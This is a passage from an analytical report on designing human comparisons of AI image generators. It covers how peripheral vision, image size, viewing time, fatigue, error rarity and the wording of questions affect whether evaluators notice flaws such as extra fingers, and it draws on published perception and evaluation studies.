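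The theory has a serious problem with photographs. If it were complete, a computer could scramble a photograph in patches while keeping each patch's statistics, and people looking at the centre wouldn't notice. Early support came from tests in which people compared two scrambled versions. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, had people compare a scrambled version with the original, and they could easily tell the difference. The theory predicted that scrambling would go unnoticed with patches about half as wide as their distance from the point of gaze. In fact, the patches had to be about 0.36 of that distance for pictures dominated by textures such as grass and fur, and 0.22 for pictures with faces, buildings or lettering.

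In a second experiment, Wallis and colleagues scrambled a single round area 6 degrees from the point of gaze. People did little better than chance in regions of uniform texture, even when the area was almost 10 degrees across, but they readily noticed all but the smallest distortions in regions with distinct objects and edges. Only four people took part, two of them authors, but the difference was large.

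Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, repeated the exercise with simpler image statistics and found the same gap between the two kinds of test. When the computer preserved contrast at each orientation and scale, people could tell a photograph from its scrambled version until the patches shrank to about 0.07 of their distance from the point of gaze, but they could no longer tell two scrambled versions apart once the patches shrank to 0.25 of that distance. Unlike Wallis and colleagues, they found that a picture's content had little effect on the patch size at which people stopped seeing the scrambling. It mainly affected how obvious the scrambling was with larger patches.

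Other critics question the mechanism. Herrera-Esposito, Coen-Cagli and Gomez-Sena (2021), in *Flexible contextual modulation of naturalistic texture perception in peripheral vision*, object that the theory leaves out how the visual system groups edges into objects and separates them from their surroundings. Cicchini, D’Errico and Burr (2022), in *Crowding results from optimal integration of visual targets with contextual information*, propose that crowding results from a way of reducing errors, not from a bottleneck. Neighbouring things in natural scenes tend to be alike, so when the visual system is unsure about one of them, it can reduce its errors by using information from the others.

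The theory can still help someone designing a comparison predict what people will fail to notice. Wallis and colleagues accept that texture statistics predict how well people do many tasks in peripheral vision, but they object to the stronger claim that the statistics explain how a scene looks. Their scrambling also broke up outlines, as a melted or fused hand does. A well-drawn hand with six fingers has no broken outline, so people who would notice a melted hand out of the corner of an eye could easily miss the extra finger. Cicchini's account suggests much the same, since borrowing from neighbouring fingers would make an odd finger look more like them. Neither group tested hands.

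### Comparing two images from memory

When two 12 cm images sit 1 cm apart, the same spot in each is almost 15 degrees apart. If an evaluator looks at the hand in the left image, the hand in the right image is so far from the point of gaze that, by Bouma's rule, shapes less than about 4.4 degrees apart (a third of the image's width) blend together. On the phone the two spots are only 6.5 degrees apart, but the hands are smaller too. In both cases, the evaluator has to look at one hand, remember it, and then look at the other.

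People remember roughly three or four objects from one glance to the next, according to Beatson and colleagues. Their review describes experiments in which people studied a scene, and researchers altered or removed an object while the viewers' eyes were moving. Viewers often missed large changes even though they knew something might change, a failure psychologists call change blindness. They did much better when the object was close to where they were looking or about to look.

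Rosenholtz relates change blindness to children's puzzles that ask the reader to spot the differences between two side-by-side pictures. She and her colleagues measured how long people took to find various changes between two alternating pictures. They then told observers what and where each change was, and tested how far from it they could look and still see it. For the changes that had taken longest to find, people had to look much closer to the change. An evaluator may therefore miss a difference because they never looked near enough to it, even if their attention didn't lapse.

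Even professionals look back and forth when they compare images. In *Gaze behavior and cognitive states during fingerprint target group localization* (2019), examiners comparing two fingerprints side by side spent a median of 67% to 82% of the comparison on the right-hand print, depending on the task, but kept returning to the left one. The researchers suggest that the examiners didn't trust their short-term memory, or that its contents were fading. *It does not look odd to me*, a study of patients with amnesia, interprets frequent switching between items as a sign that the viewer is comparing one feature at a time, which puts less load on memory.

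Voting on generated images is easier than these tasks in one respect, because an error such as a sixth finger is wrong whatever the other image looks like. The evaluator only has to remember "bad hand on the left". But they must first notice the error, and it competes for memory with the lighting, the face and whether the taxi is there. Memory matters more when both hands are slightly wrong and the evaluator has to decide which is worse. It matters most when the images are nearly identical, such as two edits of one photograph. Magnified or alternating displays can help in that case.

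On a phone, showing one image at a time makes each image twice as wide as showing two side by side, but makes it harder to glance back at the other. A button that switches between the images in the same position is a reasonable compromise, provided evaluators can use it as often as they like.

### Resolution, devices, zoom and crops

The right size depends on what the comparison is for. If the images will appear as small pictures in a shopping app, evaluators should see them at that size, and errors that aren't visible at that size matter little. Votes on thumbnails are nearly useless for checking detail in images meant for posters. A general leaderboard isn't designed for a single use, so anyone choosing a model should find out what size its evaluators saw before relying on it.

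Scaling images down makes them load quickly and fit on any screen, but it removes fine detail, including any errors in it. An image 2,048 pixels wide loses three-quarters of its pixels when scaled to 1,024, so evaluators can't reward the model for sharper fabric or penalize it for faulty stitching. Full resolution preserves these details, but on many screens evaluators have to scroll or view one image at a time. A larger picture also takes more glances to cover, so evaluators who have only a few seconds may not benefit from the extra size.

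Requiring monitors is the simplest way to get larger images, but it shrinks the pool of evaluators and changes who is in it. Four out of five participants in Kim and Kim's portrait test used a phone. If a comparison allows both phones and monitors, the operator should record the device and displayed size with every vote. The operator should also check the monitors' pixel counts. In the table, a finger spans more than twice the angle on the ordinary monitor that it does on the phone, but is displayed with fewer pixels.

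Optional zoom is easy to provide and lets evaluators judge the picture as a whole. However, people have to suspect an error, or at least be curious, before they zoom in, and a sixth finger that looks like part of a normal hand gives them no reason to. Optional zoom will therefore help most with errors that are already half visible, and when evaluators are conscientious. Without a log of who zoomed and where, the operator can't tell whether anyone used it.

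Forced zoom, in which each evaluator must view enlarged parts of both images before voting, ensures that everyone sees the details at an adequate size. It also makes each vote slower and more tedious, and it leads evaluators to think that details matter, so they may penalize a crooked button more heavily than a customer would. One way to address this bias is to collect a first vote on the whole images and a second after the zoom. The difference between the votes shows how much the close look changed people's minds, although some will keep their first answer to stay consistent.

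An enlarged crop of a hand also removes the face that was drawing the eye and most of the clutter around the hand. Enlarging doesn't add detail, since a hand that spans 5% of the width of a 1,024-pixel-wide image is only about 51 pixels wide in the original. The operator should enlarge both images with the same method so that one doesn't look blurrier. Crops can also hide errors by removing context. A strap that ends in mid-air looks fine if the crop stops before the end of the strap, and evaluators can't check whether a shadow matches the object that casts it if the crop leaves the object out.

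Cropping only hands and faces creates its own bias. It helps evaluators find anatomical errors, which people already mention most, but not errors in objects such as a buckle or a shop sign. Such crops would favor a model that draws hands well and objects badly. They would also favor a model that tends to hide hands in pockets, since there would be no hands to crop.

Cutting each image into quarters and showing each quarter at the original image's width avoids this. Every detail doubles in size, and nobody has to decide which parts are important. However, evaluators have four more views to check per image, and they may miss errors that straddle a cut, although overlapping the tiles can reduce this problem. Software can also choose the crops, but it will miss some errors too.

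### How a poor choice shows in the votes

Neither the scores nor their confidence intervals reveal that the images were too small. To find out, the operator has to vary the size.

The best way to test whether image size affects votes is to show the same pairs at two sizes and assign evaluators to a size at random. Comparing phone votes with monitor votes is easier but less reliable, since the two groups may differ in age, patience or taste. Suppose model A makes attractive images but draws hands poorly, and it beats model B in 62% of 1,000 votes on small images but only 54% of 1,000 votes on large ones. A's lead falls from 85 Elo points to 28. The standard error of the 8-point difference in vote share is about 2.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

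Even then, errors may not be the cause, because good texture is also easier to see in a larger image, and B might produce better texture. It helps to look separately at pairs in which a careful inspection has found an error in only one image. If the share of votes for the error-free image rises from 50% to 58% to 65% as the images grow, and then stays at 65%, the third size is probably large enough. If the share is still rising at the largest size, even those images are too small.

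A vote share that doesn't change with image size is harder to interpret. Evaluators may have noticed the errors at every size, noticed them at none, or noticed them and not cared. The operator can't distinguish these cases from votes alone, but can do so by planting errors and asking evaluators to point them out.

Two other signs are easy to check. If ties become rarer as the images get larger, some ties at the smaller size probably came from evaluators who couldn't see a real difference. If evaluators who zoomed in vote differently from those who didn't on the same pairs, some errors may be hard to see at the default size, although people who zoom in may simply be stricter judges.

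## Setting viewing time and session length

Evaluators can count the fingers on a hand in a large image, but they may vote without looking at the hand. The designer of a comparison can influence whether they look by setting how long each pair stays on the screen and how many pairs one person judges in a sitting.

### How long evaluators look

Published times per task range from under 6 seconds to almost half a minute, but the tasks differ a great deal. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two images they preferred and used the votes to train a preference model, which predicts people's choices. Their appendix gives response times for two example pairs. Evaluators averaged 5.74 seconds on a real photograph paired with an image from Stable Diffusion 3, with individual times from 0.9 to 22.3 seconds. They averaged 9.56 seconds on a pair of images from two generators.

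According to the appendix, "19/19 users (94.7%)" wrongly identified the real photograph in the first pair as synthetic. The count must be a misprint, because 94.7% is 18 out of 19, which also fits the pair's listed confidence score of 0.95. Those 18 people may not have made a mistake, however. The instructions asked for a preference, so they may simply have liked the generated picture better. The appendix also refers to correct identification for the second pair, even though both images in that pair were synthetic.

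In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate one image at a time on how real it looked and how well it matched its caption. The median time was 18 seconds for two sets of prompts and 14 seconds for a third. Workers probably needed the most time for the third set, which was the hardest, with long texts, rare words and misspellings.

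Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting. Their software blocked answers until a pair had been on the screen for 10 seconds, and the experts' median times were 21 to 28 seconds per pair. But each expert made five choices per pair, on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, so the medians amount to only 4 to 6 seconds per choice.

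| Study | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Choose the preferred image of two | Means of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds on two example pairs |
| Otani and colleagues | Rate one image on two questions | Medians of 14 to 18 seconds |
| Zhao and colleagues | Compare two paintings on five criteria | Medians of 21 to 28 seconds, with 10 enforced |

Judging a pair of images takes less than twice as long as rating a single image, because comparing is easier than rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions matched images. On average, they were faster and agreed with each other more when choosing between two options than when rating out of five.

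Published viewing times should include medians, because a few very slow answers, or breaks that the software counted as viewing, can raise the mean far above the typical time. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 108 hours on pairs in total, a mean of roughly 40 seconds per pair, which is far above their medians.

Slower evaluators are often better, but the extra time may not be the reason. In a pilot, Otani and colleagues gave the same 200 images, half of them real photographs, to four groups of workers selected by different entry requirements. Krippendorff's alpha in the table measures how much the workers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

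| Median time | Alpha for realism | Mean realism score, generated images | Mean realism score, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| 16 seconds | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| 20 seconds | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| 25 seconds | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The fastest group rated the generated images about one point higher than the others did, on a five-point scale, and separated them least from the photographs, as one would expect from people who overlook errors. However, this group had also met the fewest requirements, so its members may have been fast because they were careless. Making careless workers wait another 13 seconds would not necessarily make them careful.

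### Where people look in that time

The eye takes in fine detail during fixations, the short pauses between its jumps. In the experiment by Osińska and colleagues, fixations on generated images lasted 0.33 seconds on average. At that rate, an evaluator who votes after 5.74 seconds has made about 17 fixations, eight or nine per image. Covering a 12 cm image viewed from 50 cm takes more than 80 fixations, so this evaluator has looked directly at roughly a tenth of each image. Covering both images would take about 53 seconds.

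Many of those fixations are on faces. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024), participants looked mostly at the centre of the image, where the face usually was. Osińska and colleagues measured attention within one generated face that only 22% of their participants identified correctly. The eyes received 37.9% of viewing time, the mouth and nose 16.4%, the hair 11.6% and the ears 10.7%. The researchers single out the ears as a place where generators often make errors, especially where hair meets skin.

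There is less evidence on where people look first. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 eye-tracking studies with 778 participants. Only three of the studies measured how soon people looked at a particular region, and their results showed no consistent difference between AI-generated and other material.

Viewers never look directly at some errors. Deng's participants, for example, never looked at the edited region in about a fifth of trials. Small edits attracted more attention than their area alone would predict, but in one photograph a participant's gaze circled a pizza and never reached an altered clock in the lower right corner. A sixth finger is much smaller than that clock, so voters are probably less likely to look at it.

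Telling people to look for flaws changes where they look, at least in video. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as each watched 20 clips for their content and 20 to decide whether AI had made them. When people were trying to detect AI, they made more and shorter fixations on the generated clips, with longer jumps in between. In one clip, a balloon bursts while one stick on a rotating device nearby turns into two. People watching for content looked mostly at the balloon and its remains, while people looking for signs of AI paid more attention to the sticks.

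Telling evaluators that a picture is AI-generated may not make them examine it more closely. Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, showed 92 students the same 24 religious artworks, all made by DALL-E 2, without asking them to find mistakes. Half of the students believed that art students had made the pictures, and half knew that AI had. Those who knew thought less of the pictures, but the two groups did not differ measurably in the number, length or spread of their fixations.

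People who search an image efficiently or inspect it closely may still fail to recognize it as generated. In Osińska and colleagues' study, participants with digital graphics experience made fewer and longer fixations with shorter jumps between them, which the researchers interpret as more efficient search. However, these participants were not significantly better at recognizing generated images. Resulbegoviq and colleagues likewise conclude that people struggle to identify realistic synthetic media even when they inspect it closely.

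None of these experiments tracked people's eyes while they chose between two models' images. In the closest one, which Osińska and colleagues describe, de Winter's group showed people a real and a generated image of a building or vehicle together and asked which was artificial. The review by Resulbegoviq and colleagues doesn't show whether closer evidence exists, because it excluded studies that compared only AI models.

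### Falling returns from a longer look

No published study appears to have measured how the noticing rate changes during side-by-side voting, either within one pair or over a session. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of visual search, and not all of it applies equally well.

Accuracy improves fastest in the first few seconds of viewing. In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, where people judged whether images were real or generated, each extra second between one and five seconds added about 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on generated images, but each extra second between 10 and 20 added only 0.2 points. People may have checked the most likely places for errors first, and they can't see some errors however long they look.

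Evaluators may also search less carefully once they have found one error. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. In 1990, Berbaum and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a simulated lung nodule. The radiologists were worse at detecting other abnormalities in the same X-ray when the nodule was present.

Stopping the search early probably doesn't fully explain satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss one abnormality after finding another. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and colleagues had 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays showed some other abnormality. Adding the nodule had no measurable effect on how long the radiologists looked or how well they could tell abnormal X-rays from normal ones, but it made them more reluctant to report the other abnormality.

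An evaluator comparing two images has much more reason to stop searching after finding one error than a radiologist, who has to report everything important. Suppose the woman in one picture has a melted face and the woman in the other has six fingers on one hand. An evaluator sees the face, votes for the other picture and never examines the hand. The vote is sensible, but it doesn't show how well either model draws hands. As generators stop making obvious errors, evaluators may start to penalize smaller ones they used to overlook.

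If both pictures have errors of similar size, the vote may depend on which picture the evaluator searched first. Shuffling which model's picture appears on each side prevents this from favouring one model, but the votes become noisier.

### Falling vigilance over a session

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss submarines. Norman Mackworth described his experiments in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Men watched a pointer move round a blank dial one step per second for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in each half-hour.

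Men who watched a dial for two hours without a break missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 27% to 28% in the third and fourth. Most of this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, happened within the first hour. Men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed close to their initial miss rate.

Image voting should produce a smaller decline because an error in a picture stays on the screen until the evaluator votes, whereas a radar watcher who glanced away for a second lost the signal for good. The pictures also vary, and evaluators usually set their own pace. The risk of self-pacing is that bored evaluators can vote faster, and those paid a fixed sum per vote earn more per hour by doing so.

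Session length varies widely across image studies. In one crowd study with two million votes, sessions lasted 12.5 seconds, which leaves no time for fatigue. In Otani and colleagues' study, workers completed an average of 101 tasks each for one set of prompts, which takes about half an hour at the median pace. Each worker could do at most 250 tasks, or about 75 minutes of work without a break. Zhao and colleagues' experts each judged 612 pairs, which took about seven hours. Neither group of researchers reports whether judgments became worse over time.

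### More misses when errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

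This is the low-prevalence effect, and professionals show it too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a test where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

Part of the effect comes from the way people answer. Someone who has pressed "no" fifty times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it persisted in harder searches, including baggage searches, even when people could correct themselves.

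Evaluators in a side-by-side vote don't report whether an error is present, so they can't fall into a habit of answering "no". But they probably still come to expect no errors and stop looking early, because an evaluator who has seen forty good hands in a row has little reason to examine the next one.

As generators improve, evaluators may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors. If Wolfe and colleagues' figures held for images, and the share of images with an error fell from 10% to 1%, the number of errors in 10,000 images would fall from 1,000 to 100, but the number evaluators noticed would fall from 840 to 70. That would slightly exaggerate the improvement, as a twelvefold drop instead of a tenfold one, though the real figures for images could be quite different. Within one session, the effect puts models that make few errors at a disadvantage, because evaluators who have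 stopped expecting errors also overlook those of the model that makes the most.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of search with frequent targets and feedback reduced later misses. An operator could similarly open each session with a few pairs that contain known errors and point out those errors afterwards. This would probably raise the noticing rate but, like forced zoom, make the evaluators fussier than customers.

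### Choosing a minimum viewing time

For a general comparison of image quality, ten seconds per pair is a reasonable minimum. It allows five seconds per image, and accuracy improves more slowly after that. As with image size, the right setting depends on where the images will appear, so evaluators should have more time for posters and less for pictures that people will scroll past on a phone.

Time is also a large part of the cost. At 6 seconds each, 10,000 votes take about 17 hours, and at 20 seconds each they take about 56. At $10 an hour, roughly what Otani and colleagues paid their workers, the longer time adds about $390. That money would buy more than 20,000 additional 6-second votes, but extra votes would not make up for the errors that evaluators miss in 6 seconds.

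A forced wait doesn't ensure that evaluators examine an image more thoroughly. A paid worker can open another window until the button unlocks, and an honest evaluator can spend the extra seconds looking at the same face. Zhao and colleagues' study can't show whether the wait helped, because it had no comparison group without one. At least half of each expert's answers took more than twice the minimum time, so the rule probably made little difference to the experts. It would matter more for someone like the evaluator in Ma and colleagues' study who answered in under a second.

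A wait before voting may still help prevent accidental clicks and the most hurried votes. Evaluators are more likely to use it to look at the images if the site shows each one alone at full size for five seconds before displaying the pair, and pauses the timer when they switch to another window. A task, such as marking an error, gives them a stronger reason to search each image.

Response times can show whether evaluators are just waiting for the vote button to unlock. If it unlocks at 10 seconds and 40% of the votes arrive within the next second, many evaluators had probably already decided. A smooth spread between 10 and 30 seconds is more reassuring, although it doesn't prove that anyone checked details such as hands.

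The randomized test for image size works better here too. The operator varies the minimum viewing time instead of the size, and uses pairs in which only one image has a known error. If the error-free image wins 56% of votes with no minimum and 60% with a 10-second minimum, the wait has probably led more people to notice the errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the operator needs about 2,400 votes in each group, and more if each person casts many of them.

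Comparing fast votes with slow ones can't isolate the effect of viewing time. People take longer when a choice is close, so the slow votes come from different pairs. In the studies that Resulbegoviq and colleagues reviewed, longer viewing more often went with difficulty, uncertainty or checking than with preference. Because people decide easy pairs quickly, deleting every vote under five seconds will also delete many correct votes. It is safer to remove people who are fast on every pair, including the hard ones.

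### Limiting sessions and checking for drift

The usual limit on session length is half an hour, which comes from BT.500, the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation on judging television picture quality. BT.500 also has observers begin with about five practice presentations, whose scores do not count. The half-hour limit isn't based on votes on generated images, but it fits Mackworth's results and is a sensible default.

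A half-hour session with five minutes for instructions and practice fits 75 pairs at 20 seconds each. At Zhao and colleagues' pace of about 25 seconds, 612 pairs would take more than four hours, or at least nine sessions. A crowd platform can enforce the limit by capping the number of pairs per worker per day. A short break after 10 or 15 minutes takes little time, although there is no direct evidence that it helps people find errors in images.

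The order of the pairs should be random for every evaluator. If all the pairs with one model come at the end, tired evaluators will miss more errors in that model's images than in other models' images.

Repeating pairs can show whether an evaluator's judgments change. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs per expert, with at least 10 others in between, and the experts agreed with their earlier answers 78% to 93% of the time. These figures measure consistency but don't explain why answers changed. An expert who gives a different answer 15% of the time may be tired or may have found some pairs too close to call.

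To detect drift, the operator needs to repeat some pairs soon after they first appear, while the evaluator is still fresh, and others near the end of the session. If evaluators give the same answer 88% of the time after a short gap and 76% after a long one, their judgment has probably drifted, although they may also remember recent answers better. Swapping the left and right images on the repeat makes it harder to answer from memory and exposes anyone who always clicks the same side.

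Repeated pairs don't reveal errors that an evaluator misses every time. Someone who never looks at hands will give the same answer at the start and end of a session, and may well score higher for consistency than a careful evaluator who sometimes spots a sixth finger. The operator should also include pairs with a planted error in one image, randomly place each pair early or late in the session, and compare how often the same people find the errors at each point. If they find 70% of the errors early and 55% in the last ten minutes, the sessions are too long.

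## Wording the question and marking errors

An evaluator may notice a sixth finger and still vote for the image, because the question was only which image they liked better. Whoever runs the comparison has to decide whether errors should count when evaluators miss or forgive them, and word the question accordingly.

### Whether unnoticed errors should count

One position is that an error no viewer notices does no harm, because most pictures are made to be looked at and succeed if they please everyone who sees them. On this view, a plain preference vote is the right measure, since voters weigh light, composition and errors much as customers would. A developer who relies on evaluators hunting for errors may reject a beautiful picture over a small flaw, such as a badly drawn buckle.

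The opposing argument is that errors voters miss can still matter later, when someone enlarges the image, prints it, studies it or uses it to train another model. They can also matter when many more people see the image. If only 2% of people notice a sixth finger in an advertisement, they can hardly change the result of a side-by-side comparison. But if 10,000 customers see the advertisement, about 200 will notice the finger, and one may mock it online.

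Some image errors do harm even when nobody notices them. For example, a student who misses an error in a diagram of the hand's bones learns the anatomy wrong.

Overlooked errors also affect training, because a preference model learns from votes and can't learn about errors that voters missed. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) asked trained evaluators to score images for plausibility, meaning freedom from distorted or impossible things. They compared these scores with those of PickScore, a preference model trained on people's choices between two images. The correlation was 0.01, practically zero, while PickScore's correlation with how well an image matched its prompt was 0.35. PickScore is designed to choose between images made from the same prompt, so comparing its scores across prompts is a hard test, but it was equally hard for both qualities.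 Training a generator to score well on such a model would probably do little to fix errors such as malformed hands.

Training on judgments about errors helps. Liang and colleagues built a program that predicts their evaluators' plausibility scores, and used it to pick images for further training of Muse, a Google image model. Six people then compared images from the old and new versions on 100 prompts. They judged the new version's image more plausible in 52% of cases and the old version's in 17%.

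The first position is right about pictures that exist only for their effect on viewers, as long as the voters see them the way the eventual viewers will. It is wrong when those viewers look more closely than the voters did, or when someone relies on the picture being correct.

| Use of the images | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Pictures that people scroll past in an app | Preference, at the app's picture size |
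| Advertisements and posters | Preference, plus a check for errors at full size |
| Diagrams, instructions and product pictures | Errors, judged by people who know the subject |
| Training other models | Preference and errors, recorded separately |
| A general leaderboard | Preference and errors, as two rankings |

### Asking about oddness instead of preference

*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) shows how a ranking can change with the question. The study compared four models on 282 prompts, with four images per model for each prompt. It collected 26 votes through phone apps on every pair of images for each of three questions, for a total of more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen work for Rapidata, which sells this kind of data collection, and the paper promotes its service.

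One question asked which image people preferred. Another asked which was "more plausible to exist" and had "fewer odd or impossible-looking things". The third asked which image better reflected the prompt, and people saw the prompt only for that question.

| Model | Preference | Fewer odd things | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
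| Midjourney | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

These are Bradley-Terry scores, scaled so that the four models' scores add up to 100. A model's chance of beating another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Flux.1 came first on every question. Stable Diffusion rose from last on preference to second on oddness, while DALL-E 3 fell from second to last. By these scores, DALL-E 3 would win 52.4% of votes against Stable Diffusion on preference but 48.8% on oddness. That is a lead of 16 Elo points on preference and a deficit of 9 on oddness.

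The 3.6-point change is small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. About 117,000 votes per question compared these two models directly, but they cover only 282 prompts, so the standard error is larger than it would be if the votes were independent. If I guess that DALL-E 3's share of the votes varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for each question would be about 1.2 points, and the change between questions would be about twice its own standard error. The change is probably real, but the exact order of the bottom three models is uncertain.

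A technical fault adds to the uncertainty. After finishing the paper, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen discovered that 19 of Stable Diffusion's prompts had become corrupted, which produced bland or senseless images. They estimate that this affected about 1.5% of comparisons and call the effect negligible. But in their design, Stable Diffusion appears in half of the comparisons for each prompt, so the figure should be about 3.4%. Among comparisons that include Stable Diffusion, it is 6.7%, which could easily matter in such a close contest. If Stable Diffusion won only 10% of preference votes against DALL-E 3 on the corrupted prompts, it must have won slightly more than half on the others.

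The fault could therefore explain why Stable Diffusion came last on preference, but it is less likely to explain the difference between the questions. To explain that difference, Stable Diffusion's share of the votes on the corrupted prompts would have to be 53 points higher on the oddness question than on the preference question. Bland pictures might produce that gap, since a picture can be dull without containing anything odd, but senseless pictures would not.

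DALL-E 3 may also have lost votes on oddness because it followed the prompt. Some prompts described impossible scenes, such as "A pizza cooking an oven". Most of the models drew a pizza in an oven, but DALL-E 3 drew the pizza doing the cooking. A voter who can't see the prompt will naturally call that picture the odder one.

The votes on oddness are also weak evidence about fine-detail errors. Sessions for the preference and oddness questions lasted 12.5 seconds on average and included up to three pairs, so some pairs got only about four seconds on a phone screen. Few people would find a merged strap in that time, whichever question they were asked. The votes probably reflect obvious faults and the picture's overall realism.

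All four models are out of date, so the ranking no longer helps buyers, but the study is still useful for designing questions. Evaluators should see the prompt when they answer a question about errors. The question should also ask about only one thing, because a drawing of a dragon can be free of mistakes without being plausible. A better wording would be "Which image has more mistakes that the prompt did not ask for?" To measure the effect of wording, the operator can randomly assign each evaluator to one question. If everyone has to answer both the preference question and the error question, preference should come first, because people who have just searched for mistakes will probably still be looking for them when they answer the next question.

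### Comparing question formats

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares side-by-side choice with three formats in which people judge one image at a time. Forty people gave about 108,000 answers on images from four models. In every format, they judged how well images matched their prompts, so the results apply to visual errors only by analogy.

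| Format | What the evaluator does | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Rates the match from 1 to 5 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Word by word | Marks each word of the prompt that the image gets wrong | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| Question list | Answers questions that software wrote from the prompt | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Side by side | Picks the image that matches better | 0.39 to 0.60 |

People agreed more when they broke the judgment into small parts, and the paper's examples show why. Three people scored the same imperfect image for the prompt "The raccoon holds the cat" 2, 3 and 4. They may have seen the same fault and disagreed only on how many points to deduct. Another evaluator took a point off an image of a giraffe that matched its prompt perfectly, perhaps because the picture was grey.

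The low agreement on side-by-side choices doesn't necessarily mean the format is worse. Alpha tends to be higher when the items differ a lot, and two models' images for the same prompt may be almost equally good. People who agree that both images are fine may then disagree about which is better.

The format also affected the ranking. On prompts from existing collections, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the second-highest average on the 1-to-5 score but the lowest on the question list. On prompts written to test particular skills, such as counting or colour, it came last in all three single-image formats. Wiles and colleagues also looked at individual pairs, using only prompts that people could judge reliably, and found that each single-image format predicted the side-by-side choice about 71% of the time.

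The detailed formats take longer. Marking every word took about 30 seconds more per image than giving a score. These formats can also miss errors that the list of questions doesn't cover. For a wood carving of an owl, the software's questions covered whether there was an owl and whether there was a wood carving, but not whether the owl was the carving. This gap is much larger for fine-detail errors. A list based on "a woman hailing a taxi in the rain" will cover the woman, the taxi and the rain, but not how many fingers she has.

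### Painting over the errors

Evaluators can instead mark errors directly on the image, so nobody has to predict them. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) tested this at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*. They chose 30 prompts that often lead to errors and generated one image per prompt with each of three models. Six evaluators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning scored each of the 90 images from 1 to 5 for realism and absence of errors. They also painted over the faulty regions with a digital brush, and the share of the image they painted was its error score.

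| Method | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% confidence interval | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.50 | 62.2% |
| Painting | 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.89 | 0% |

Extreme disagreement is the share of images on which the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 40% of the scale. On the 1-to-5 scale, this is a difference of at least two points, which occurred on 56 of the 90 images. For painting, it means the share of the image one evaluator covered was at least 40 percentage points larger than the share another covered.

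The fall to 0% is therefore largely built into the measure, because few errors are anywhere near that big. An extra finger may cover only about 0.1% of the image. If one evaluator paints the finger and another leaves the image blank, they disagree about whether it has an error, but their scores differ by only 0.1% of the scale. In a later evaluation of four models, Eldesokey and colleagues report average scores that imply evaluators painted only 0.2% to 0.5% of the image area. The painted areas may have been larger in the experiment, where the prompts were chosen to be difficult, but reaching the threshold would still require an evaluator to paint nearly half the image.

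The rise in alpha is better evidence, because alpha compares the disagreement on each image with the variation across all images. But a few large errors can dominate it. Suppose two evaluators paint ten images. In nine, one evaluator paints a spot covering 0.2% of the image and the other paints nothing. In the tenth, which has a melted face, they paint 10% and 9%. Alpha for measured quantities usually uses squared differences, which makes it 0.99 in this example, even though the evaluators disagree about whether nine of the ten images contain any error. The wide confidence interval around 0.82 suggests that a few images may have strongly influenced that result too.

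Painting still has advantages over scoring. People don't have to decide how many points to deduct for a bad hand, and developers can see from the marks what to fix. Maps of the marks also show what people disagreed about. Everyone marked the clear defects, but they differed on how far a defect spread and on whether reflections or compression marks counted as defects. Eldesokey and colleagues kept the instructions short to resemble ordinary crowd work, and they think fuller guidelines would reduce these differences.

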